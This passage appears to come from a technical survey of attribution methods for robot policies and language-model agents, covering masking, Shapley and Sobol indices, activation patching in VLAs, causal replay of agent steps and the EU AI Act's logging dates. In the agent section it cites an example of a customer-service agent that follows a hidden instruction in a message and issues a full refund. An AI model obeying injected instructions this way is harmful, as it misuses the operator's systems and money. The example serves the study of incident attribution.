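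Unrealistic combinations can also create the effect that the analyst is trying to explain. Frye and colleagues generated sets of 20 noisy readings of a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings pointed to the opposite value from the rest. They trained a model that detected every outlier, then checked whether the first five readings received the highest credits. Marginal masking failed this check for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more, because it mixed readings from different cases and so created new contradictions. On a robot, an image that contradicts the joint angles could have a similar effect.

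Frye and colleagues therefore recommend conditional masking. They propose learning it from data by training a network either to generate realistic values for the missing inputs or to predict the model's average output directly from the known inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues instead convert each input to a normal scale, predict it from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors between cases. This reduced the importance of one input in the house-price model from about 220 to 0.72. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal, which is unlikely for camera images.

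Beechey and colleagues chose conditional masking partly because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that the usual objection, that conditional masking can credit inputs the policy doesn't use, matters less in practice because neural networks tend to make some use of every input. This defence is weaker than it seems, because conditional masking can still give a large share of the credit to an input the policy uses only slightly.

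Another approach is to try several replacements and see whether the results agree, as Kim and Park did with grey, blurred and noisy images. Agreement makes it less likely that one odd replacement produced the result, but all of their replacements were unlike normal camera images. How easy an explanation is to understand doesn't show whether the replacement was a good one either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the version that draws every missing input independently, even though it produces the most impossible combinations.

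However, strange inputs are sometimes the right ones to test, because cameras go black and joint sensors get stuck. An engineer who wants to know how a robot would handle such a fault should use whatever the faulty sensor would send, even if it never appeared in the policy's training data. The type of fault matters too, since π0.5 displaced other objects far more often with a frozen wrist image than with a black one. A frozen image looks normal, so a stand-in that is realistic on its own can still disrupt the policy.

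## How joint effects should be credited

Once the analyst has chosen an output and a stand-in for missing inputs, every group of inputs has a value. When part of the effect needs two inputs at once, the analyst must still decide how to credit each one. The joint effect can be reported separately, divided between the two inputs, or counted in full for both. Langbein and colleagues call the resulting credits pure effects (such as first-order indices), partial effects (such as Shapley values) and full effects (such as total indices).

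*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) compares the conventions on the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five terms has variance 1, so the total variance is 5.

| Input | Joint effects kept separate | Divided equally | Counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 11/6 | 3 |
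| x₂ | 1 | 11/6 | 3 |
| x₃ | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Only the equal division adds up to the total variance. Keeping the joint effects separate leaves out two terms, and counting them in full includes x₁x₂ twice and x₁x₂x₃ three times.

### Two readings that are useless alone

Suppose a robot's motor may be wired either way round. One sensor measures the signed distance e to the goal, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Another detects the wiring w, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of e. The policy outputs the action a = we.

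If we know only the distance, the command is equally likely to be e or −e, so its average is zero. If we know only the wiring, the average is also zero, because the goal is on the left as often as on the right. Both first-order indices are therefore 0. Both total indices are 1, because knowing either reading without the other leaves all the variance. Dividing the joint effect equally gives each reading 0.5.

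The readings have different roles even though they receive equal shares. The wiring determines only the direction of the command, and the effort, a² = e², depends only on the distance.

### Two sensors that do the same job

Suppose two sensors always report the same distance, and the policy can work with either. Removing one changes nothing, so an analyst who removes one input at a time finds neither important. Removing both leaves the robot unable to navigate. Each sensor alone explains as much of the variance in the robot's actions as the two do together.

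| | Wiring and distance | Duplicate sensors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each | 0 | 1 |
| Total index of each | 1 | 0 |
| Equal division | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The last row is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), where v is the share of the variance explained. Kim and Park averaged the same expression over groups of other blocks. Its sign distinguishes the two cases, whereas equal division gives the same credits in both.

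Redundancy also complicates experiments inside a network. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Deleting a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of the cases they tried on SmolVLA and 92% on OpenVLA-OFT. They see this as a sign that several features carry the same concept. But deleting a feature the policy doesn't need would also have no effect. Deleting related features together would help distinguish between these explanations.

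### Shapley effects

Art Owen proposed in 2014 to apply the Shapley formula to explained variance. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named the results Shapley effects and argued that neither the first-order nor the total index deals adequately with interactions. The value of a group S of inputs is

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]),

the variance of the output that the group explains. Song and colleagues also proved that the effects stay the same if v(S) is instead the variance that remains, on average, when all inputs outside S are known.

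For independent inputs, the Shapley effect of input i is the sum of σ²ᵤ/|u| over all groups u that contain i, where σ²ᵤ is the variance of that group's term in the Hoeffding decomposition. Each input gets half the variance of a two-input term and a third of the variance of a three-input term. The effect therefore lies between the input's first-order and total indices. For the cart with a speed setting, the effects are 0.45 for the goal, 0.45 for the position and 0.1 for the speed.

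Shapley effects are also defined for dependent inputs. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) points out that an earlier extension of the Hoeffding decomposition to such inputs can give negative importance. An input that doesn't affect the function's output would then rank above one that does. Shapley effects are never negative, because learning the value of another input never reduces the explained variance.

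With only two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and total indices, whether or not the inputs are dependent. With three or more dependent inputs, it can fall outside the range between those indices. Suppose the motor's wiring sensor has a duplicate. Each copy has a first-order index of 0, because knowing the wiring alone does not help predict the action, and a total index of 0, because the other copy can replace it. The Shapley effects are 1/6 for each copy and 2/3 for the distance. An analyst who looked only at the first-order and total indices might discard both copies, and the robot would drive the wrong way half the time.

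Owen and Prieur prove that two inputs get the same Shapley effect whenever each determines the other. In their example, 10⁶x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 10⁶x₂, the inputs get equal credit even though x₁ has by far the larger coefficient and variance. They consider this reasonable because the output is a function of either input alone. As with the road signs, though, the Shapley effect measures how well an input predicts the output, which may differ from how much the policy uses that input.

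An input's credit also depends on how many copies of it there are. Suppose a command is the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, and the robot has one sensor for the first and three identical sensors for the second. The first sensor gets 1/2 of the credit and the other three get 1/6 each, although the two quantities matter equally. For the same reason, seven overlapping joint readings could each look unimportant next to one camera.

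As with other Shapley values, the main drawback is the amount of computation. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo reduce the work for k inputs from the order of k! · k to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. They add that Shapley effects are needed only if the inputs are dependent or the first-order and total indices are far apart. When the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect lies between the two indices, so computing it would add little if they nearly agree.

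### Measuring an interaction

Shapley effects give no information about which inputs interact, as Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019) note in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. They therefore apply the Shapley interaction index to explained variance. For a pair of inputs i and j among n, the index is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

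where the sum runs over all groups S without i and j. The weights are those of a random order in which the pair arrives as a single player. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a positive second bracket as synergy and a negative one as antagonism. For the variance of independent inputs, the index can't be negative, so redundancy of the duplicate-sensor kind shows up only when the analysis allows for dependence.

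*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that these interactions and the individual credits do not sum to the total effect. The wiring and distance readings have Shapley effects of 0.5 each and an interaction of 1, which sum to 2, while the duplicate sensors' numbers sum to 0. An analyst can report both kinds of number but should not present them as parts of one total.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) makes the credits sum to the total again. The analyst chooses k, the size of the largest groups that get their own credit. With k = 2, an input's own credit is the effect it has alone. A pair's credit is the average of the second bracket over all orders of the inputs, where S is the group of inputs that come before both members of the pair. The wiring and distance readings get 0 each and their pair gets 1, while the duplicate sensors get 1 each and their pair gets −1, so the credits sum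 to 1 in both cases.

The method assigns the joint effects of more than k inputs to groups of size k. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series, whose last term includes everything the earlier terms leave out. In the five-term function above, the pair x₁ and x₂ gets 1 for its own term and 1/3 for its share of x₁x₂x₃. The other two pairs get 1/3 each, although neither has a term of its own. The Shapley interaction index gives the three pairs 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2.

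The rule that assigns joint effects to the highest-order interactions is an extra axiom, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes as favouring those interactions. For a robot, this could make the individual credits uninformative. Hardly any robot completes a task using only one input in one phase, so nearly all of Kim and Park's blocks would get almost no individual credit, and the rest would go to pairs.

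An analyst who has the value of every group can compute all these indices without further runs. Sampling takes fewer runs, but with 20 blocks there are 190 pairs to estimate instead of 20 single credits, and each sample for a pair needs four values.

### The scene and the instruction

A robot's camera images and its instruction can also have a joint effect. Grant and colleagues studied this effect in five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion weights, using ACT, a smaller policy that receives no instruction, as a control. They ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation.

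Giving OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction lowered its success rate far more on LIBERO's Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, than on the Object suite. The table shows the drop in percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and the other policies tested on both suites.

| Policy | Object suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4 | 86 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| X-VLA | 40 | 84 |
| π0.5 | 59 | 87 |

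Every policy's performance dropped more where the scene was ambiguous. The pattern was similar when the instruction named the wrong object. GR00T N1.5 still succeeded in 50% of Object trials but in none of the Goal trials. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier using each VLA's internal state identified which kind of instruction it had received with over 99% accuracy. The policies therefore encoded the instruction even where it barely affected their actions.

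Some of the loss may come from the masking. SmolVLA never succeeded on the Object suite with an empty instruction, and it did no better with a single word or an irrelevant sentence. A second version of SmolVLA lost only 3 points on the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld. The first version may fail on unfamiliar text, whatever the scene shows.

### Writing one run's activations into another

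Grant and colleagues also intervened on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They recorded the activations from a successful run, then used them to replace the corresponding activations at every step of another run, letting the rest of the network run as usual.

π0.5 has a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that turns the result into motion. Grant and colleagues recorded the first part with the correct instruction and wrote its activations into runs with an empty one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on the Goal suite and from 22% to 70% on the Object suite. A rise from 62% to 78% on the Spatial suite could be due to chance. With OpenVLA-OFT, a similar procedure gave about 14% on every suite. That policy rarely fails on the Object suite with an empty instruction and no intervention, so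 overwriting its activations must have done damage of its own.

Grant and colleagues take the recovery in π0.5 as evidence that the visual context dominates. However, the recorded runs had the correct instruction, so their activations contained information from both the instruction and the image. The recovery fits a joint effect of the two at least as well as it fits visual dominance.

A narrower test by Grant and colleagues supports that reading. They replaced the instruction with filler words and changed π0.5's activations only at those words' positions. On the Goal suite, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 trials with the filler alone, 139 with the real instruction, and 137 with the filler plus the average activations from the real instruction. Adding a single fixed pattern of numbers at those positions produced 113 successes, while a random pattern of the same size produced 6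 and another task's pattern produced 2. Comparable changes restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. In at least four of the five VLAs, then, the signal from the instruction selects the goal when a scene allows several.

Writing one task's activations into the action expert during another task made π0.5 move more like the recorded task than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The figure was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 99.8% for X-VLA, but these two figures exclude steps at which the actions matched both tasks about equally well. Including those steps lowers them to 77.9% and 39.5%. GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA followed the recorded task only a little more than half the time. The procedure had no effect on ACT, so the control is inconclusive for that model.

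Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm controlled by π0.5, which they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. They instructed the arm to do one of two tasks, either putting a soft toy in a bowl or stacking two blocks, and inserted the activations from the other task.

| Activations written in | Blocks task instead of toy | Toy task instead of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
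| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight toy trials that did not count, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Grant and colleagues then moved the object in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on air or on whatever was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that the scene selects among them. The injections are weak evidence for this. In π0.5, the injections overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, leaving almost nothing to compute. Grant and colleagues report that, with the same starting noise, the policy then outputs exactly the recorded action. The arm was in effect replaying a recording, so it would have gone to the object's old position whatever the policy had learned. Without the injection,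 the arm reached for the object in its new position. The trials with changed instructions are better evidence of how the scene and the instruction share control.

### Why the choice of scenes matters

A simple policy illustrates such a joint effect in a variance analysis. The robot sees either one cup, on the left or the right, or two cups. The instruction is "left" or "right" at random. With one cup, the arm goes to that cup regardless of the instruction, and with two it follows the instruction. If a fraction p of scenes have two cups, the instruction's first-order index is p², its total index is p, and its Shapley effect is the average of the two.

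| Scenes with two cups | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy is the same in every row. An analyst who tested only scenes with one cup would find the instruction irrelevant under all three conventions, and no rule for dividing joint effects can correct that error. Testing OpenVLA-OFT only on the Object suite would lead to nearly the same mistake.

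### Choosing a convention

An engineer who wants to remove a sensor should count joint effects in full, because the other sensors will stay in place. The total index is 1 for the wiring sensor, which the robot can't do without, and 0 for each of the duplicates, so either duplicate can be removed. The engineer then has to repeat the analysis, because the remaining duplicate's index has risen from 0 to 1. Testing overlapping sensors as a group shows earlier that they can't all be removed. The first-order index is the right one for choosing a single sensor to install on a robot that has none.

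Shapley effects suit a ranking of many inputs because they add up to the total variance. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) notes that first-order and total indices may not, which makes it harder to judge whether one input matters more than another. However, the analyst should first group readings that largely duplicate one another, or the ranking will depend on how many copies there are. A Shapley effect also doesn't predict how much is lost when an input is removed. It was 0.5 in both of the two-sensor examples, although removing one sensor loses everything in the first and nothing in the second.

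To describe how a policy works, it is better to report joint effects separately, with their signs. "The instruction determines the action when there are two cups" is more useful to an engineer than a credit of 0.055. With many inputs there are too many joint terms to list, so a practical compromise is to report the first-order and total indices along with the few strongest interactions, remeasured on fresh runs as Kim and Park did.

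## Whether later steps may respond

An input at one step of a run also affects the outcome through the agent's later decisions. An analyst who changes the input must therefore choose whether to let those decisions change too.

If the analyst replaces the cart's first goal reading with its mean, zero, the first action changes by −g/2. If the cart then repeats its original second and third movements, its final position also changes by −g/2, which is the direct effect. If the policy instead chooses the later movements afresh, they compensate for most of this change, and the final position changes by only −g/8, as in the earlier re-runs. This is the total effect. The total effect minus the direct effect, +3g/8, is the mediated effect, the part that arises because later decisions change.

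| Goal reading replaced | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total effect | Size of mediated ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −g/2 | +3g/8 | −g/8 | 3 |
| Second | −g/2 | +g/4 | −g/4 | 1 |
| Third | −g/2 | 0 | −g/2 | 0 |

The ratio in the last column is the share of the effect that passes through later steps only if the direct and mediated effects have the same sign, and a policy that corrects its own errors tends to give them opposite signs. For the first reading, the share would be 300%. The second row is easier to misread, because a ratio of 1 could be taken to mean that the reading works entirely through later steps, but its direct effect is twice its total effect.

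The direct effect also depends on how the policy's actions are defined. If the cart's policy output target positions instead of displacements, repeating the original third action would send the cart to its original end point. The direct effect of the first reading would then be zero, while its total effect would still be −g/8.

Goyal's test on simulated robots compared direct and total effects, while Kim and Park's re-runs of whole tasks measure total effects.

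### Agents that act through text

A language-model agent chooses an action, such as a search or a call to a company's payment system, reads the result, and then chooses again. The language model is the policy, and its steps form a closed loop much like a robot's. An analyst usually wants to know which step caused the outcome.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because it only carried out the previous decision. Shah's method makes one of five possible changes to a step, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this many times to estimate how often the outcome is bad.

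| Intervention | What the analyst does at the chosen step |
|---|---|
| Resample | Draws the action again from the same model in the same situation |
| Action | Forces a particular action |
| Observation | Replaces the result that a tool returned |
| Context | Edits the text the model has read so far |
| Policy | Uses a different model from this step onwards |

Shah's attributions rely on resampling, which changes only the draw and so needs no stand-in from outside the policy. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes other methods that delete a step or substitute a better one. Deletion is also one of the baselines in the benchmark that *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds from more than 1,300 annotated runs. Deleting a step can leave the agent with a conversation it would never have had, the same problem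 that unrealistic masks cause for images.

Resampling has its own problem, because the agent also makes its later decisions again. If the analyst redraws the order look-up and lets the agent continue, the agent may decide against the refund this time, which makes the look-up appear to have mattered. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Redrawing the look-up or the decision sometimes prevents the refund, but redrawing anything later does not, so the rule selects the decision.

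Measuring the effect of one step at a time can't describe a failure that needs two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing either one while the other stays wrong lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. The Shapley formula splits the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. Shah's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

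### A chain of four steps

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) adopts the five interventions unchanged and examines resampling on an invented agent whose effects can be worked out by hand. The agent takes four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1.

| Step | How it gets its value | Part in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First inert step | 0 or 1 with equal probability | None |
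| Retrieval | 0 or 1 with equal probability | Counts for half, and influences the tool call |
| Second inert step | 0 or 1 with equal probability | None |
| Tool call | Copies the retrieval if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, otherwise takes the opposite value | Counts for half |

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the run Mahale explains, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, the random number was 0.77, and the outcome was 1.

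After redrawing a step, the analyst can let the later steps use fresh random numbers, as Shah does, or make them reuse the numbers from the original run. Simulation engineers call the second option "common random numbers" and have long used it to reduce noise in comparisons, but here it changes the quantity being measured.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, reused randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
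|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing the first inert step also redraws the retrieval and the tool call, so the outcome averages 0.5, a change of −0.5. Redrawing the retrieval has the same effect. With reused randomness, redrawing the inert step changes nothing after it, so its effect is exactly zero. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the tool call then also becomes 0 because 0.77 is below 0.9. The outcome again averages 0.5.

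For the direct effect, the analyst redraws the retrieval but pins the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, averaging 0.75. This is somewhat artificial, because the tool call would be 1 only one time in ten when the retrieval is 0. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the policy would have been to take the pinned actions, separately for the re-runs where the redrawn action differs from the original.

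Mahale proves that with fresh randomness, the first inert step and the retrieval have equal effects on every run of this chain. Likewise, an inert step in any agent always has the same effect as the step after it. Redrawing a step and everything after it gives the average outcome for an agent that has reached that step. If the step is inert, its value does not change that average, so redrawing from the next step gives the same result.

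This also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the average outcome before each step from the average after it. The average outcome is 0.5 both before the chain starts and after the first inert step. It rises to 0.95 once the retrieval is 1, stays there after the second inert step, and reaches 1 after the tool call. The steps therefore get 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, which add up to the difference between this run's outcome and the initial average. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a change the advantage of an action. An analyst can compute it from the re-runs that Shah's method already makes, without any record of the original random numbers.

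The drawback is that the order of the steps affects how a joint effect is divided among them. In Shah's test with two mistakes, the average probability of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3 after the first and to 1 after the second. The first mistake would get 0.21 and the second 0.70, although they have the same role in the failure.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a compromise between fresh and reused randomness, in which a later step keeps its original action if it faces the same situation as before and draws a new one otherwise. Whether this helps depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation excludes the inert steps, the first inert step gets an effect of zero. If it includes everything that has happened so far, as the text given to a language model usually does, redrawing the first inert step changes the situation half the time, and that step gets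 an effect of −0.25.

### When a decisive step scores zero

Reusing randomness can also make a step that matters appear to have no effect. On about one run in ten, the random number is 0.9 or higher and the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. The outcome is then the average of a 0 and a 1, whichever value the retrieval has. Redrawing the retrieval with the same random number doesn't change the outcome, so the retrieval's total effect is zero, like that of the inert steps, even though its direct effect has size 0.25. In a check on 300 simulated runs, Mahale found 18 such runs, and the total effect was zero in all of them.

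The zero is correct in that a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome of that run. It is misleading only if read to mean that the retrieval did nothing. An exact zero requires the two routes to have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at other weights, but the routes can still nearly cancel. If the retrieval has a weight of 0.6 and the tool call 0.4, the effect on such a run has a magnitude of 0.1, a fifth of its magnitude on an ordinary run.

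The effect also depends on how the random number enters the tool call. Suppose the tool call instead gives 1 whenever the random number is below its current probability of giving 1, which is 0.9 after a retrieval of 1 and 0.1 after a retrieval of 0. In normal use, this agent produces every sequence of values with the same probability as Mahale's. But in a run where the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, the random number must be at least 0.9, so the tool call would still have been 0 if the retrieval had been 0. The effect of redrawing the retrieval is therefore −0.25 instead of zero.

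Observing the two agents cannot reveal the difference between them, because it concerns what would have happened with the same random number in another situation. Kouye and colleagues met the same difficulty with total Sobol indices. For a real language model, the analyst can read the sampling code, but the choice of code is then part of the explanation. The change in the average outcome does not have this problem, since it is 0.45 for the retrieval in both versions, even on a run where the tool call takes the opposite value.

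The test also gives a misleading zero when redrawing an action never changes it. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing it would return the same value every time, so its measured effect would be zero even though it counts for half of the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differs from the original.

### Two answers about one run

Mahale compared the point-of-commitment rule with choosing the step that has the largest total effect under reused randomness. In 60 simulated runs of the chain, the point-of-commitment rule always selected the tool call, while the largest-effect rule selected the retrieval in 52.

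Mahale points out that the two rules can disagree without either being wrong. The first finds where the outcome became settled, and the second finds the action that made the difference. An engineer who wants to add a last check before money leaves the account needs the first rule, while one deciding which part of the agent to repair may learn more from the second.

The count of 52 has little meaning beyond this chain, because the chain's design implies that the two rules will select different steps in about nine runs out of ten. They select different steps whenever the tool call copies the retrieval's value. When the tool call takes the opposite value, the retrieval's effect is zero and both rules select the tool call.

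The step that the point-of-commitment rule selects also depends on the number of re-runs, so two analysts could apply the rule correctly and blame different steps. In the run explained above, redrawing the tool call changes the outcome one time in ten. With ten re-runs, the analyst would see about one change, too few to distinguish the effect from zero, and the rule would usually select the retrieval. With hundreds of re-runs, it would select the tool call.

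### Reusing randomness in text

Shah leaves direct effects for later work because reusing randomness is hard once two runs contain different text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program uses a random number to pick one. If the earlier text changes, so do the probabilities, and the same random number may pick a different token.

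Suppose the model must choose between "ask", "approve" and "deny". The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each word, in that order, with each segment's length equal to the word's probability. It then picks the word whose segment contains the random number.

| Word | Original probability | Original stretch | Probability after the change | Stretch after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
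| Ask | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Deny | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |

The probability of "approve" is the same in both runs, but the range of random numbers that produces it has moved. A random number of 0.25 gives "approve" in the original run and "ask" in the changed one. The runs produce the same word with probability 0.8.

Maximal coupling, the method Mahale recommends, raises this to 0.9, the highest value possible. It keeps the original word whenever that word's probability has not fallen. If the probability has fallen, as with "deny", the chance of keeping the word is the new probability divided by the old, here 2/3. Otherwise the method switches to a word that has become more likely. Each word still has the correct overall probability in the changed run. The analyst needs both sets of probabilities for every token,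 so they must either have stored the original set or run the model again on the original text.

The gap is much larger with a realistic vocabulary. Mahale compared artificial distributions for which maximal coupling gave 82% agreement. Reusing the random number directly gave 63% agreement with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.44% with 100,000. The exact figures depend on how the distributions differ, and Mahale did not test a real language model. Even with maximal coupling, two texts would soon differ. At 82% agreement per token, twenty consecutive tokens would match about 2% of the time, and each disagreement would make the texts diverge further.

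Repeating the original run exactly can also be difficult. At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time. But in a Thinking Machines Lab experiment that Mahale cites, 1,000 attempts at this setting produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests slightly changes how results are rounded. Software designed to avoid this produced the same text every time. Shah instead reports how often a replayed action matches the original. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between plain replays.

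### What the operator must record

Computing these effects after an incident depends on what the operator recorded at the time. Mahale lists twelve requirements, which fall into three groups.

| Purpose | What the operator must keep |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run | The order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that determines the outcome |
| Replay it with one change | The source of each random number, the token probabilities, the exact model, software and hardware, the kinds of side effect each tool can have, and any outside data a tool read |
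| Let others check the result | Logs that last as long as the technical documentation, a way to join the logs of different companies, and the sign of every effect, with a count of the cases excluded from any ratio |

Many programs take the next random number from a running sequence, so one extra call in a re-run shifts every later number, and the analyst gets fresh randomness without noticing. Mahale's solution is to compute each number only from the identity of the run, the step and the repetition. This takes almost no effort when designing the system, but nobody can add it afterwards. Storing the token probabilities is the most demanding requirement. Attribution is possible without them but less precise.

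The last item in the table covers the misleading ratio from the cart. In a variant of Mahale's chain, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the ratio is 4/3. A loan-application agent could show this pattern if a retrieved document supports approval but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this ratio before noticing the problem, which statisticians described in 1995, and now excludes any step whose direct effect is opposite in sign to its total effect or larger in magnitude. For the cart, this rule would exclude the first two goal readings.

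Mahale also planned to test whether the information that monitoring tools already display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, can be used to identify the steps with the largest effects. There is no result yet because the test needed a live system, which was not available.

### The dates in the EU's AI Act

Mahale argues that European law has created a need for such records before requiring anyone to keep them. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, while the duty to keep logs starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. The official texts support both dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains the logging duty because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the right to an explanation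 in Article 86, so the Act's general starting date applies to that right.

It is less certain that anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Under another amended article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if those systems change significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would delay the right for most systems now in use. Mahale describes the right as already in effect, which the starting date supports, but does not discuss these two limits.

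The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the organisation that uses the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Commission's *Article 12* requires logging, but specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Neither requires an account of an individual step's effect, so a company could comply with both and still be unable to determine which search or tool call led to a rejected loan.

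### What carries over to robots

The definitions of direct, mediated and total effects apply equally to robots and language-model agents, but the practical difficulties differ. Reusing randomness is usually easier for a robot. The analyst can give a flow-matching policy the same starting noise in both runs, and a slightly different image then usually produces a slightly different movement. An exception is when the arm is about to choose between two cups, where a small change in the image may change which cup it picks. With a language model, the same random number can select a different token after even a small change in probabilities. This happens when the sampler assigns each token in the vocabulary an interval between 0 and 1, because changing one token's probability can shift the boundaries of all the intervals after it.

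Resampling suits language models better. The cart's policy has no randomness, so resampling any of its actions would return the same action, and every effect would be zero. For such a policy, the analyst has to change an input instead, which again raises the question of what to replace it with. Keeping an action when the situation is unchanged is also of little use for a robot, because its state almost never repeats exactly.

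The point-of-commitment rule is useful only when the outcome can be settled before the run ends. If the outcome is the cart's final position, the rule always selects the last goal reading, because even a small final movement changes where the cart stops. If the outcome is whether a cup is still standing, the rule would be more informative for a robot that knocks the cup over early in a run.

Pinning later actions also works differently for robots and language-model agents. A robot can always repeat its recorded movements, even if its gripper now misses the object. Robots that use action chunks do something similar in normal use until each chunk ends. In a language-model agent, a pinned action may make no sense after the change. For example, if a redrawn search finds a different customer, nothing in the conversation supports the original command to refund the first customer's order.

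The largest practical difference between agents is how well an analyst can restart them from the same state. A simulator can be reset exactly, thousands of times, but a real robot arm returns to its starting conditions only approximately. A language-model agent's tools may send emails, delete files or pay out money, and re-running them would repeat those actions. Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. But an imitation tool built from a recording can answer only the requests in that recording. If the re-run makes a different request, the analyst has to invent a reply, and the measured effect then depends partly on that reply. Mahale would have the re-run refuse to use any tool with irreversible effects and record each refusal, since leaving out those cases also changes the result.

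## How an attribution can be tested

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a robot policy, partly because nobody knows how a deep network uses its inputs. But knowing the policy exactly would not be enough. We know the cart's formula, and the goal's share of the variance still depends on what we explain. It is 50% for the first action, 98% for the final position and 9% for success. An attribution can be right or wrong only as an answer to a stated question, such as how far the cart's end point would shift without the first goal reading.

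Researchers use six substitutes for ground truth.

| Test | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | The result does not depend on a quirk of one method | The methods may share an error |
| Overlap with objects people think relevant | The map fits human expectations | The policy may not use those objects |
| Reconstruction of the action | The credits contain enough information to predict the action | Different credits may predict the same action |
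| Intervention in the environment or inputs | The change has the predicted effect | Another kind of change may have a different effect |
| Planted cause | The method can find a cause of that kind | Causes in real policies may be harder to find |
| Human annotation | The result matches the annotators' judgement | The annotators may be mistaken or have a different question in mind |

### Moving the bricks

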